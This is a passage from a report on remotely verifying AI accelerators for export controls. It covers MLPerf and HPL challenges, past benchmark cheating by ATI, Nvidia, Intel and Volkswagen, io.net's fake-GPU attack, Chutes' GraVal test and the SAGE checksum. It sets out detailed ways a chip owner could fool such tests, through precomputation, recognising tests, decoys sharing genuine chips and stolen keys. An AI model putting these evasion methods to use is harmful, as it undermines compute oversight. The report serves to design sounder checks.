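| Answer cheap to check | Accuracy yes, the work behind it no | Yes |
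| Speed only the claimed model reaches | No, newer chips and software do better | No, older chips beat some newer ones |
| Load on the whole chip | Good, including the links | Memory and 64-bit units, few AI circuits |
| Answer tied to the device key | No | No |
| Healthy chips pass reliably | Times vary with luck and software | Steadier, but one slow GPU delays the rest |
| Bearable cost | 71 to 236 accelerator-hours for DeepSeek-V3 | About 3,400 GPU-hours for 10,000 H100s with nearly full memory |

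MLPerf's main problem as an attestation challenge is that a good score does not show when the training took place. A verifier can test a trained model on new data with fairly little compute, but anyone who has run the benchmark once can return a stored copy of the model. To confirm that the cluster did the training during the challenge, the verifier has to repeat at least part of it on trusted machines.

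Inference is easier to check than training because its answers are independent of each other, so the verifier can recompute a random sample. If 5 percent of the answers are wrong, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them 99.4 percent of the time. Every training step builds on the one before, so the verifier could sample steps only if the prover saved copies of the model along the way. For DeepSeek-V3 at two bytes per parameter, each copy is 1.3 terabytes.

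Halving *n* cuts HPL's work by a factor of eight. But the smaller matrix fills only a quarter of the memory, and the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data, so the result is a weaker measure of each chip's speed. Both benchmarks also require the operator to stop every job on the cluster at the same moment, which can cost more than the test itself.

### What a cluster-wide run can and cannot show

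If a verifier tests a random 1,000 of an owner's 10,000 registered GPUs, the owner can use the other 9,000 to do the work of any that are missing. If the verifier tests the whole fleet at once, no registered GPU has spare capacity, so the owner would need undeclared accelerators to replace the missing ones.

The result also sets a firm minimum on computing power. If the matrix is fresh and the machine uses the standard method, reaching 561 petaflops takes at least 8,400 H100s, since none can exceed 67 TFLOPS. Eagle has 14,400, so even an honest result confirms only 58 percent of its chips. The verifier can raise the estimate by assuming typical efficiency, but then a cheat with unusually good software could hide missing chips.

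A training run or an HPL run also shows that the accelerators can exchange data fast enough to work on one problem, but not that they are in one building. HPL can be split between two sites so that they exchange only one half of the reduced matrix. In the example with 10,000 H100s, this is about 320 terabytes in 20 minutes, or roughly two terabits per second, which a large cloud company could carry between its data centres. Training is harder to split at the speeds in the MLPerf results, but an owner with a loose time limit might manage it.

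A cluster-wide run produces a single trained model or solution vector, which does not show which chip did what. A cluster registered as 1,024 GB300s could therefore be 512 Rubins with 1,024 stolen keys. The verifier could assign each registered GPU a block of the HPL matrix and have it sign a hash of its finished block. The signatures would create a record for each device, but they would not prove that the device did the work.

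A failed run is just as hard to trace. One bad cable among thousands can slow the whole job, and the owner will blame a bad cable. The verifier could test each half of the cluster, then split the slower half and repeat, narrowing 1,250 servers to one in about eleven rounds. The rest of the cluster would have to keep running its own tests in every round, because idle servers could do the work of the part under suspicion.

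## Precomputation and special-casing: how predictable tests have been gamed

Precomputation means preparing answers before the test is set, so it works only if the cheater already knows the input. Special-casing means recognising a known test and treating it differently from ordinary work, which requires only a sign that a test is running, such as a file name, a familiar series of operations or the time of day. MLPerf's compliance tests check for stored answers and for systems tuned to the test's known settings. Makers of graphics cards, processors and cars have cheated in similar ways.

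A nonce that changes the computation prevents precomputation if it has enough possible values. Suppose a verifier generates two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices from a 32-bit seed and accepts a 32-byte hash of their product as the answer. An H100 PCIe at peak speed needs roughly 20 milliseconds per product, so 1,000 of them could compute the answers for all 4.3 billion or so seeds in a day. The table of answers would fill 137 gigabytes, and any number of decoys could keep a copy. A 128-bit seed has too many possible values for any computer to build the table.

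The nonce doesn't stop special-casing, because the task is still recognizable as a test whatever numbers it contains. If the verifier checks the answer, the cheat can't skip the work, but he can still pause his other jobs, raise the chip's clock speed or pass the task to a better chip, then go back to normal.

### ATI and Quake III

In 2001 reviewers often compared graphics cards by running the game Quake III. The driver from ATI, which AMD later bought, contained code that looked for the game by name, according to Slashdot's *Carmack On ATI's Driver Modifications*. When the driver found the game, it changed how it handled MIP maps, the smaller copies of a texture that a GPU uses for distant surfaces. Tom's Hardware's *RADEON 8500* reported noticeably higher frame rates and visibly worse images. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) doubted that players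 would notice the difference.

The hardware site HardOCP renamed Quake 3 to show that ATI's driver gave the game special treatment. A small program changed every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack" and saved the result as Quack3. On the same machine, Quack3 ran about 15 percent slower, according to Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?*, so the game ran about 18 percent faster under its original name.

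ATI said the loss of image quality was a bug. Shacknews' *ATI Cheating Benchmarks* lists three statements that read like an admission, including one that ATI tuned for the game because reviewers used it as a benchmark, but it is unclear who made them. A few weeks later ATI released new drivers. In Shimpi's *ATI's Radeon 8500* (2001), the image quality matched that of Nvidia's competing GeForce3 and the speeds were within 4 percent of each other.

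Some people defended ATI, including the reader who sent the story to Slashdot, who thought it reasonable to put extra work into the most popular game on Windows. That is fair for people who play Quake III, but reviewers were using the game to predict how the card would run other games, and the name check did nothing for those.

### Nvidia and 3DMark03

Futuremark's test program 3DMark03 scored graphics cards on how they drew several game-like scenes. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) found eight mechanisms in Nvidia's drivers for detecting the test. One reacted to the loading screen, and most of the others reacted to particular shaders, the small programs that a GPU runs to draw a scene. In the fourth game test, the driver replaced the water shader with a faster one of its own, which more than doubled the frame rate early in the test on some systems.

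Nvidia's driver also relied on known input. The camera followed the same path in every run, so Nvidia could work out beforehand which parts of the sky would never appear on screen, and the driver cut them off just outside the view. Members of Futuremark's paid testing programme had a version with a camera they could move freely. When they turned it, the sky ended abruptly.

Futuremark then changed the program's code without changing what it computed. Swapping two registers, where a shader stores its numbers, was usually enough to stop the detection. With the altered version, the score of a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4 percent. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1 percent, which is how much the driver had raised the score. The score of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro fell 1.9 percent, almost all of it in the fourth game test, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver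 had altered that test too.

Nvidia, which had left Futuremark's programme before the audit, responded that Futuremark seemed to have built a test to make Nvidia's products look bad. In early June the companies issued a joint statement that withdrew the charge of cheating, as The Register (2003) reported, and Futuremark now called Nvidia's changes application-specific optimisation. Eleven days earlier, its audit had described them as "totally different from optimization", since a proper optimisation leaves the image exactly as the developer intended.

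Tom's Hardware found that the optimisations the patch had blocked were active again in a later Nvidia driver. On the patched test, the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra's score rose from 4,729 to 5,715, while its score on the processor part stayed almost the same. In November Futuremark (2003) released another patch and announced that it would count only scores from that version run with approved drivers.

### Intel and SPEC CPU 2017

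The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of computer companies and research institutions, publishes the best-known processor benchmarks. It distributes them as source code, which the tester compiles for a particular chip. A better compiler therefore raises the score, which SPEC allows if the improvement also helps other programs.

ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported that SPEC began adding a warning in February 2024 to results obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number at more than 2,600. One of them, for a Cisco server (SPEC, 2023), now has a note that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". This optimisation improved the result for one benchmark, xalancbmk, which converts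 XML documents into other formats. SPEC left the old results in its database but will not publish new ones that use the optimisation.

According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, the optimisation could raise the overall integer speed score by 9 percent and the throughput score by about 4 percent. Each score is a geometric mean of ten benchmarks, so a very large gain in one benchmark produces a much smaller gain in the score. If only xalancbmk benefited, it must have run about 2.4 times as fast in the speed suite and 1.5 times as fast in the throughput suite.

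SPEC's note did not explain how it had found the optimisation, but signs of it were visible in the public results. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an older chip using the old compiler to a newer, faster chip of nearly the same design using a compiler without the optimisation. The newer chip won nine of the ten benchmarks but fell well behind on xalancbmk. Intel had removed the optimisation before SPEC added its notes. It told TechRadar that it respected SPEC's decision and was concentrating on customers' real workloads.

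The rules for CPU 2026, the successor that SPEC released on 5 May 2026, ban any "benchmark special", defined as a method tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that it would not reasonably apply to independently written programs (SPEC, 2026). A method breaks the rules if a name, path or similar sign of the benchmark triggers it, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation. A vendor can defend a method by showing that it speeds up independent, real-world code by more than 1.75 percent, based on the medians of ten runs. SPEC assumes that testers are honest and employs no independent auditor, so its approach would not suit a regulator.

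Legitimate improvements can be just as large as forbidden ones. Within days of the release, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. With the newer version, sealcrypto, a benchmark for encrypted data, ran 63 percent faster on an Intel chip, about 90 percent faster on an AMD chip and 129 percent faster on an Nvidia chip. The testers could not tell which of the many changes was responsible, and nobody has accused the compiler's developers of cheating. If a verifier had based a time limit on the older version, a device less than half as fast as the Nvidia chip could have met it by using the newer one.

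### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's software gamed emissions tests by recognising them, without storing any answers. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

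Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update that helped little. It admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

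A random schedule of speeds would have made the software harder to write, but it probably would not have prevented the cheating, because the steering wheel of a car on rollers still hardly moves. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use.

### Which methods work from a distance

HardOCP's renaming trick is easy for a remote verifier to use, since the verifier writes the challenge program. It can change the function names, matrix sizes and order of operations in each version, so a detector that matches a fixed signature will miss it. But the prover's software can instead identify a test by its sender, since every task from the regulator's address is a test. The verifier could avoid this by posing as an ordinary customer, but only where the owner sells computing time to strangers.

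A remote verifier can also vary the input, as testers did with the free camera in 3DMark03. This works better remotely than renaming does, because a cheater has no prepared answers even when they know they are being tested.

ServeTheHome's comparison suggests sending several tasks and checking whether the results are consistent. An H100 PCIe should be about half as fast in 64-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit, and its memory should deliver about 2 terabytes per second. A card that does well on one task and badly on the others is suspicious. This will catch careless cheats, but a prover with stronger hardware can slow each task down to match an H100.

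The researchers' road test of the Volkswagens is the hardest method to copy. They attached their own instruments to the exhaust, so the car's software had no control over the readings. A remote verifier has only the data the prover's computer sends, and even the response times include whatever happens on the prover's network. An independent measurement would require someone on site, for example an inspector who opens the server or puts a meter on its power supply.

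### What a diagnostic gives away

A decoy can return DCGM's fixed memory patterns without storing them, and fresh random data alone does not prevent this. If the GPU has to fill 60 gigabytes with numbers generated from the verifier's seed, a decoy can store only the seed and recompute each number when the verifier asks for it. To show that the memory exists, the test must make recomputing the data slower than reading it back, for instance by making each block depend on many earlier blocks.

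A fixed test duration helps a cheater plan. DCGM's targeted_stress test lasts 30 seconds by default, so the owner of a weaker card can cool it beforehand and run it above its normal power limit to keep up for that long. The verifier can prevent such planning by sending each new seed only after the previous answer arrives and stopping at a random point.

Vendors distribute diagnostics publicly as ready-to-run programs, so a cheat can study them before the test. He can run the diagnostic on a genuine GPU, record what a pass looks like and read the thresholds from the configuration file. He can also note features by which a modified driver could recognise the program, such as its function names and its sequence of matrix sizes. This preparation can defeat a test that reports only "Pass", but it helps much less when the result is a number that nobody could know before the test.

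Test times known in advance let several decoys, or several owners, share a few genuine chips. If a verifier tests each chip for 10 seconds once a day, at known times spread evenly over the day, one genuine GPU could do the work for 8,640 registered chips while decoys with stolen keys sign the answers. If the tests are monthly, smugglers could even move a borrowed set of chips between data centres in time for each inspection.

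Surprise tests force a cheating owner to keep genuine chips ready at all times, but this may still be cheap if the verifier tests few chips at once. Suppose 1,000 of an owner's 10,000 registered GPUs are missing. A surprise test of 100 randomly chosen chips will include about 10 of the missing ones, and a standing reserve of 20 genuine GPUs would be enough to replace them in all but about one in a thousand such tests. Only a test of all 10,000 at once, such as a cluster-wide benchmark run, would force the owner to replace every missing chip.

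### Can a fully public test be sound?

Futuremark's patches kept its test secret for only a few months at a time. Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. By this principle, a verifier could publish the whole challenge program and its time limits without weakening the test, provided that the input is fresh and no method is faster than the intended one.

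Publishing the test would also help honest owners, who could rehearse it and dispute a false alarm. In its audit, Futuremark conceded that cheating in its kind of benchmark might be no harder than in a game, but argued that cheats were much more likely to be caught because anyone could use its tools to examine the test. Game developers rarely release the source code that an outsider would need to prove cheating.

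Bitcoin mining is a public test of this sort. Everyone knows the rules, every block brings fresh input, and a miner can win only by computing huge numbers of hashes. Fresh input has not stopped people from finding faster ways to do this. Custom chips now do the work many thousands of times faster than the ordinary processors that miners first used, and in 2016 Timo Hanke described a shortcut that saves about a fifth of the work.

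How easily a prover can game a matrix multiplication test depends heavily on which matrices the verifier chooses and what answer the prover must return. The table shows some careless designs for a test that multiplies two 30,000 × 30,000 matrices, *A* and *B*. The standard method needs 27 trillion multiplications per product.

| Careless design | Shortcut | Work left |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of *A*'s entries are zero | Skip the zeros | A tenth of the multiplications |
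| *A* is the product of a 30,000 × 100 matrix and a 100 × 30,000 matrix | Multiply *B* by each small matrix in turn | 1/150 of the multiplications |
| The answer is the sum of all entries of *AB* | Multiply *A*'s column sums by *B*'s row sums | 30,000 multiplications and about 1.8 billion additions |
| The task is to calculate *A* to the power of 1,024 | Square *A* ten times | 10 matrix products instead of 1,023 |
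| The GPU repeats the same product for three minutes | Calculate it once and wait | One product |

Random, dense matrices rule out the shortcuts in the first two rows. If every entry is an independent random number, there are hardly any zeros to skip, and the matrix almost never splits into much smaller ones. Matrices from real AI models make a worse challenge, because developers can often round their numbers or remove many of them with little loss of accuracy.

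The other rows show that random input is not enough if the verifier requests a result that the prover can easily calculate without the full product. A sum is such a result, but a cryptographic hash of every entry is not. The random check from the second requirement, in which the verifier compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr* for a random vector *r*, has the same problem unless the prover commits to the whole matrix *C* before learning *r*. If the verifier tries to save bandwidth by sending *r* and asking only for *Cr*, the prover can calculate *A*(*Br*) with 1.8 billion multiplications and never compute *C*.

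Some shortcuts work on any matrices, including random ones. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each split into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using it once saves 12.5 percent of the multiplications, and applying it to blocks within blocks, five levels deep, saves about half. On a GPU the extra additions and memory traffic cancel much of that gain. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible, so the verifier has to rely on decades of research having failed to produce a practical one. The verifier should base the time limit on the fastest known software rather than on the standard method.

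A cheater can also compute at lower precision than the verifier requested. Futuremark gave low-precision shaders as an example of how a driver can cut its workload, and a GPU could similarly use its much faster 16-bit circuits for a product that should be computed in 32-bit. Because the check has to tolerate some rounding error, a loose tolerance would let the less precise answer pass.

The verifier could avoid rounding by using whole numbers. Nvidia's tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers and add the results in 32 bits, which is enough for exact answers at this size. The verifier could then reject any answer with a wrong entry, without allowing a tolerance. Strassen's method would also become less useful, because its extra additions produce numbers that don't fit in 8 bits. The test would still run on the circuits that AI workloads use, but it would not check whether the chip's floating-point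 arithmetic works.

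## Performance checks in GPU rental networks: io.net and Chutes

GPU rental networks already use computation to check hardware that they cannot physically inspect. These networks own few or no GPUs. They rent out spare GPUs from individuals and small data centres and pay the suppliers, often in their own cryptocurrencies. Anyone can join, usually without giving a name. If a network pays for every GPU that appears to be connected, it is cheaper for a supplier to fake GPUs than to buy them.

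After a public incident in April 2024, the GPU rental network io.net introduced a computational puzzle to check suppliers' hardware. Chutes, a platform that runs AI models on suppliers' GPUs, built its test from matrix multiplications, which makes that test the most similar commercial check to a challenge workload.

### The fake GPUs of April 2024

In March 2024 io.net, built on the Solana blockchain, raised $30 million at a $1 billion valuation and started a reward programme for suppliers. Many suppliers expected an airdrop, a free handout of the company's upcoming token, and hoped that more GPUs would earn them more tokens.

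io.net had little defence against invented machines. Its *Business technical* argued that rental by the hour was "time based and not compute based", so the company only had to show that a GPU was fully committed to the customer who had booked it. The company's software on the supplier's machine looked for other programs and monitored consumption. These checks may catch a supplier who rents out one GPU twice, but they assume that the GPU exists. According to CryptoRank's *Io.net CEO details recent Sybil attack and new security measures* (2024), the attackers imitated the signals of genuine GPUs, and the new connections at first looked normal, with valid "heartbeats", the regular messages that show a machine is online.

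Most of what is known about the attack comes from the company. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes Ahmad Shadid, then chief executive, who said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in one spike and described a "multi-day game of cat and mouse" to remove them. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* lists two of the methods, selling virtualised GPUs and using leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on the public page listing the network's hardware.

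io.net had by then improvised a crude challenge workload. *Token and Reward Related News*, a set of notes from before the token's launch, describes the company sending fast, heavy jobs to workers it suspected and banning those that could not finish. A fake with no processor behind it cannot survive such a test, but the company had to suspect the machine first.

io.net then made suppliers restart with updated software, and active connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. The company said that much of the fall came from genuine machines that could no longer report that they were online because their owners had not yet updated. This probably explains part of the fall, but it could explain most of it only if the network had contained hundreds of thousands of genuine GPUs, and the company's later counts are far lower. According to Shadid's post-mortem, as reported by Protos, the network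 had listed over half a million machines, of which 120,000 passed io.net's tests. Cheats had inflated that number too, and the final count was about 12,000 "clusterable, verifiably active and real GPUs".

Even with the new check, the number of "verified" devices was a poor guide to how much computing power io.net could supply. Cryptonary's *AI + DePIN* (2024), an investment newsletter, copied three figures from io.net's public page that June: 817,992 devices had connected in the previous 30 days, 117,343 had passed the new check, and 19,578 were ready for a customer's cluster. The other five sixths of those that passed were not all fakes, since a genuine device can be unready.

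Critics thought the true figure was lower still. *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery* (rargulati and Shkreli, 2024) reports that Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, found four different totals on io.net's pages, ranging from 7,648 to 564,306. He put the real number at 320 because a customer could rent no more than that. His method gives a minimum, since a supplier's GPU might be unavailable for an innocent reason. io.net's chief strategy officer replied that the network served tens of thousands of compute hours a month, and hinted that Shkreli had ulterior motives. The reply does not refute the charge. If a compute hour means one GPU running for one hour, about 70 GPUs running continuously would supply 50,000 a month. Shadid called much of the criticism reasonable.

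### What io.net's check computes

According to Coinlive, Shadid said after the attack that a proof-of-work process now covered every device and that io.net would publish its logs. The check ran every six hours in June 2024 and now runs every hour. io.net's *Proof of Work* describes a puzzle like those in cryptocurrency mining. The server sends a challenge, and the device searches for a number that produces a result with a set pattern, such as a certain number of leading zeros. The server checks the solution and confirms that the device has the amount of memory it reported.

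If the pattern is *k* zero bits at the start of a hash, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the device needs 2ᵏ guesses on average. For *k* = 40 that is 1.1 trillion guesses, and the server checks the winning one with a single hash. Nobody can prepare the answer before the challenge arrives. Matrix multiplication has a much lower ratio of solving work to checking work.

The drawback is that the result depends partly on luck. If a device needs an average time *m* to find a solution, the chance that it is still searching after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*). io.net does not publish its time limit. If the limit were five times the average for the claimed model, a genuine card would fail 0.7 percent of the tests, or about one every six days at one test an hour, while a card with half the speed would pass 92 percent. io.net warns suppliers that a correctly configured device may fail by chance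 and advises them to try again.

A verifier could remove most of the luck by asking for 10,000 solutions to a much easier puzzle. The total time would then vary by about 1 percent from run to run. A limit 5 percent above the average would pass nearly every card of average speed and reject the half-speed card. Healthy cards of the same model would still differ in speed.

The puzzle also tests the wrong part of the chip, because mining puzzles of this kind run on a GPU's integer units. A card whose tensor cores had all failed could still solve one. io.net compares its puzzle both to Bitcoin's, which needs almost no memory, and to the one Ethereum used until 2022, which read at random from several gigabytes, so it is unclear how much of the card's memory the puzzle loads. io.net does not explain how it confirms the reported amount of memory.

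Honest suppliers fail for several other reasons. The card may be busy with another job, or its driver may be too old. io.net says that Windows machines with more than three GPUs have "a high probability of failing". The verifier can also break down. io.net's *Previous incidents* (2024) records four outages of the proof-of-work service between 25 July and 24 September of that year. In a rental network, a supplier loses some rewards after a false alarm, until the next test.

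The hourly check can occupy a device for up to 15 minutes, a quarter of its time, so io.net skips machines that a customer has hired. This load is far too high for a working AI cluster, but it limits cheating with a shared card. If the check takes the full 15 minutes, one genuine card can pass it for at most four registered devices an hour, even if the tests never overlap.

io.net has since announced two other checks. Invezz's *io.net partners with NovaNet to launch zero knowledge proofs for GPU ID* (2024) describes a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, that a GPU's specifications "meet or exceed" what the supplier promised. Such a proof can show that a program ran correctly on certain inputs. It contains no clock and cannot tell whether the inputs came from a real card, so the verifier still has to time something. The other plan, with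 the company FLock.io, was to send devices language-model tasks and compare the results with what their stated speed and memory should allow, as reported in Coinspeaker's *io.net Partners with FLock.io to Develop First Proof of AI*. That would load the circuits customers actually pay for.

### GraVal, step by step

Chutes belongs to Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays its participants in tokens. Its suppliers are anonymous and earn according to the computing time they provide over seven days. They range from owners of single cheap cards to operators of servers with eight H100s, so the most obvious way to cheat is to register a cheap card as an expensive one.

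Chutes checks for this with a library called GraVal. According to Chutes' guide for suppliers, GraVal runs when a supplier adds a server and again each time an application starts on it. The company's security documentation only outlines the method, and the company keeps GraVal's code closed.

The GPU first generates matrices from a seed, which comes from device information according to the supplier guide. If that were the only input, the calculation would never change, and the card's owner could store the result. The security documentation also mentions a random challenge, but only where it describes the encryption key, so the challenge may not change the matrices.

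The GPU then carries out a series of multiplications, for which 95 percent of its memory must be available, or 76 GB on an 80 GB card. A weaker card takes longer, so the timing is good evidence against a T4 being passed off as an H100. The timing is weaker evidence that the memory is present. An H100 PCIe needs about 20 milliseconds to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in single precision. Fetching both from the server's main memory takes about 9 milliseconds, and a card can do that while it works on the previous pair. An equally fast card with half the memory could therefore keep up. With matrices of 1,000 rows, the multiplication would take about 40 microseconds and the fetching about 130, so a card without enough memory would be measurably slower. Chutes does not state its matrix sizes, and it tells suppliers to install about as much main memory as GPU memory, which is enough to hold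 the matrices that don't fit on the card.

GraVal returns diagonal slices of the matrices instead of the whole result, which greatly reduces data transfer. Chutes claims that this still gives cryptographic proof of the full multiplication, but whether it does depends on how the matrix products are linked. Computing only the diagonal of one product of 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 67 million multiplications instead of 550 billion. If the products are independent and the validator sees only their diagonals, a cheater can skip more than 99.9 percent of the work. If each product is an input to the next, the cheater has to compute every product but the last in full. Chutes calls the matrix multiplications "consecutive", which suggests a chain, but does not explicitly say that each product is an input to the next.

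The validator, Chutes' name for the verifier, uses the elapsed time and the pattern of memory use to judge the GPU's speed and capacity. Like any timed test, this shows only a minimum speed, which is enough for Chutes because suppliers have no reason to pass off a faster GPU as a slower one, such as an H100 as a T4. If the timing code runs on the supplier's machine, the supplier can try to alter it. Chutes relies on separate closed-source components to detect changes to its software there.

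Finally, GraVal derives an encryption key from the random challenge and the card's UUID, which the driver reports. Chutes encrypts traffic to an application with these keys and says that only the advertised GPU can decrypt it. This connects the test to the jobs that follow, because a supplier who passes the test on a borrowed H100 and then runs the jobs on a cheaper card has to transfer the key to that card.

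GraVal's key is weaker than the device key in a GPU's fuses, however. Anyone who administers the server can read the UUID, so any secrecy must come from the calculation and the closed code. Another GPU that performs the same calculation with the same UUID could in principle derive the key, which is 32 bytes long and easy to copy. The key therefore shows that some sufficiently fast hardware did the calculation with the expected UUID.

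Chutes also tests machines between deployments. A monitoring service asks a server for the hash of a random slice of the AI model's files, which shows that the right model is on the disk. Another component attaches a hash to each token the model generates, tied to the model's name and version, to show that the server used that model. Both checks are meant to catch suppliers who substitute a cheaper model, which hardware tests would not reveal. Chutes removes a supplier who fails or does not answer.

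### The move to confidential-computing GPUs

Both networks now also use hardware attestation. io.net rents out confidential virtual machines with H200s, on which customers can run Nvidia's attestation software themselves in about half a minute. It says it offers them because customers with sensitive data should not have to rely on a provider's assurances. These machines are a separate product, and the rest of the network still uses the hourly puzzle.

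Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) introduced a mode in which an application runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the machine's owner cannot read. Intel processors encrypt the virtual machine's memory, and Nvidia GPUs encrypt their traffic with the processor. In 2026 Chutes was speeding up its move to using only such machines, according to TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes' Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, and accepted that some models would drop off the platform in exchange for better privacy, security and validation.

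The main reason for the change was privacy. GraVal encrypts a customer's prompt on its way to the supplier, but the supplier controls the computer that decrypts it and can read it there, which a performance test cannot prevent. Agar explains in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that the change also makes checks harder to tamper with. A virtual machine's disk stays locked until Chutes' server has compared the signed measurements of the machine's software with the expected values. Chutes repeats the attestation when the supplier's server joins the network and whenever an application starts. The main weakness of a DCGM report was that a supplier could swap the test program for one that prints "Pass", and the new checks prevent this.

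Agar calls open source "a practical prerequisite for any credible security claim", because outsiders can then work out what the measurements should be. Chutes has published the code of the confidential system for this reason, but GraVal's current version doesn't meet that standard.

The change has drawbacks. Old and cheap cards such as the T4 cannot produce Nvidia's attestation evidence, so a network that requires it loses those suppliers. Agar found that on servers without NVLink, the encrypted route between GPUs is too slow for splitting one model across several cards. The change also shifts trust to Intel and Nvidia, and Agar notes that Nvidia's design does not cover an attacker who taps the wiring on the circuit board.

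Attestation does not stop a relay either. In June 2026, Chutes' *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* described how a supplier could pass a genuine attestation and then redirect the customer's connection to another, insecure machine. It proposed including the virtual machine's connection key in the signed evidence and having the customer's software accept only that key. This works because the customer is about to send data to the machine. It does not help a regulator, who sends no data and wants to know where the chip is, which a secure connection does not reveal.

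### What carries over to export controls

The table compares the two computational checks. Hardware attestation has the same strengths and gaps here as in Nvidia's fleet service.

| Requirement | io.net's puzzle | GraVal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | Yes | Only if the challenge changes the matrices |
| Answer cheap to check | Yes, one hash | Less data to send, but the validator needs the right values |
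| Speed only the claimed model reaches | No, and luck blurs the result | No, shows a minimum speed |
| Load on the whole chip | Integer units and a memory check | Compute and most of the memory, no links |
| Answer tied to the device key | No | No, tied to a readable identifier |
| Healthy chips pass reliably | Chance failures, drivers, outages | No published failure rates |
| Bearable cost | Up to 15 minutes an hour | Runs only at enrolment and deployment |

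The io.net case is good evidence that a network paying for connected GPUs can end up with far more fake GPUs than real ones if it has no computational test, and that even a rough test removes most of the fakes with no hardware behind them. It is much weaker evidence about how well tests work against skilled opponents. The io.net attackers wanted tokens, so a test stops them once faking a GPU costs more than the reward. A smuggler who has sold an H100 abroad is protecting a deal worth tens of thousands of dollars and probably has other H100s that can answer the test in its place.

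Rental networks can also tolerate mistakes that a government cannot. io.net can withhold a supplier's rewards for an hour on a doubtful result, and Chutes can expel an anonymous account without proving fraud. Customers provide a second check, since someone who pays for an H100 and gets a slower card will notice and complain. This check is missing when owners use their accelerators themselves.

Chutes began with a performance test and is now relying more on attestation, whereas a regulator would add a performance test to attestation it already has. A typical cheat on these networks rents a machine or writes a script and is unlikely to extract a key from a chip. A regulator has to plan for a chip owner who might extract a key and use it to forge the GPU's part of the evidence. To guard against both, the regulator could run the timed test inside an attested virtual machine, measure the time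 from outside, and check the full answer. An opponent would then need both a stolen key and enough computing power to finish within the time limit, though an opponent with spare genuine chips would already have the computing power.

Governments have some advantages that io.net lacked. They know who bought the chips, can require a contract before the sale, and can send an inspector to a named building. io.net had to sort 1.8 million connection attempts from strangers within days, using only software.

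## Timed workloads designed as challenges: SAGE and the 2026 GPU tests

Researchers timed computers to establish what they were long before GPU rental networks did. In *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems* (2003), Rick Kennell and Leah Jamieson had a server send an unknown computer a program that calculated a checksum over the computer's operating system. The program mixed in side effects of running on real hardware, such as how often the processor missed its cache of memory addresses. Kennell and Jamieson expected an impostor to take too long simulating those effects. A year later, in *Side Effects Are Not Sufficient to Authenticate Software*, Umesh Shankar, Monica Chew and J. D. Tygar altered the system and added a little code that supplied the original values whenever the checksum read a place they had changed. The altered system still gave the right answer in time, and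 they argued that schemes of this kind were unlikely to work without trusted hardware.

Later designs tried to make the substitution trick slower. SWATT reads memory in an unpredictable order, so a cheating program has to check whether each read touches a changed location. Pioneer fits its checksum so closely to the Pentium 4 processor that any extra instruction slows it down. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to GPUs.

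### SAGE's checksum

SAGE runs on an Nvidia A100 and protects a user whose GPU is in a computer that may contain malicious software. The verifier is a small program on the same computer, inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor. It sends the GPU a random challenge and a program called the verification function, then starts a timer. The verification function returns a checksum of its own code, and the verifier calculates the correct checksum independently. A correct answer that arrives on time is evidence that the GPU is running the unmodified function and has no time to run anything else.

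Every thread on the GPU starts with numbers derived from the challenge and then repeats a short loop. The thread uses its checksum to pick an address in a 512-kilobyte block and reads the value there. The block holds the function's code and some random filler. The read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and while the thread waits, it shifts and adds the numbers in its registers, the small storage slots beside the arithmetic units. It then adds the value it read to the checksum, which determines the next address.

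An attacker who has altered the function cannot tell in advance which reads will touch the alteration, so he must test each one. The design tries to leave no spare capacity for these tests by running 221,184 threads, enough to fill all 108 of the A100's processing blocks, and using every available register. Any extra value would have to go into slower memory, which takes about 30 cycles to reach instead of 4.

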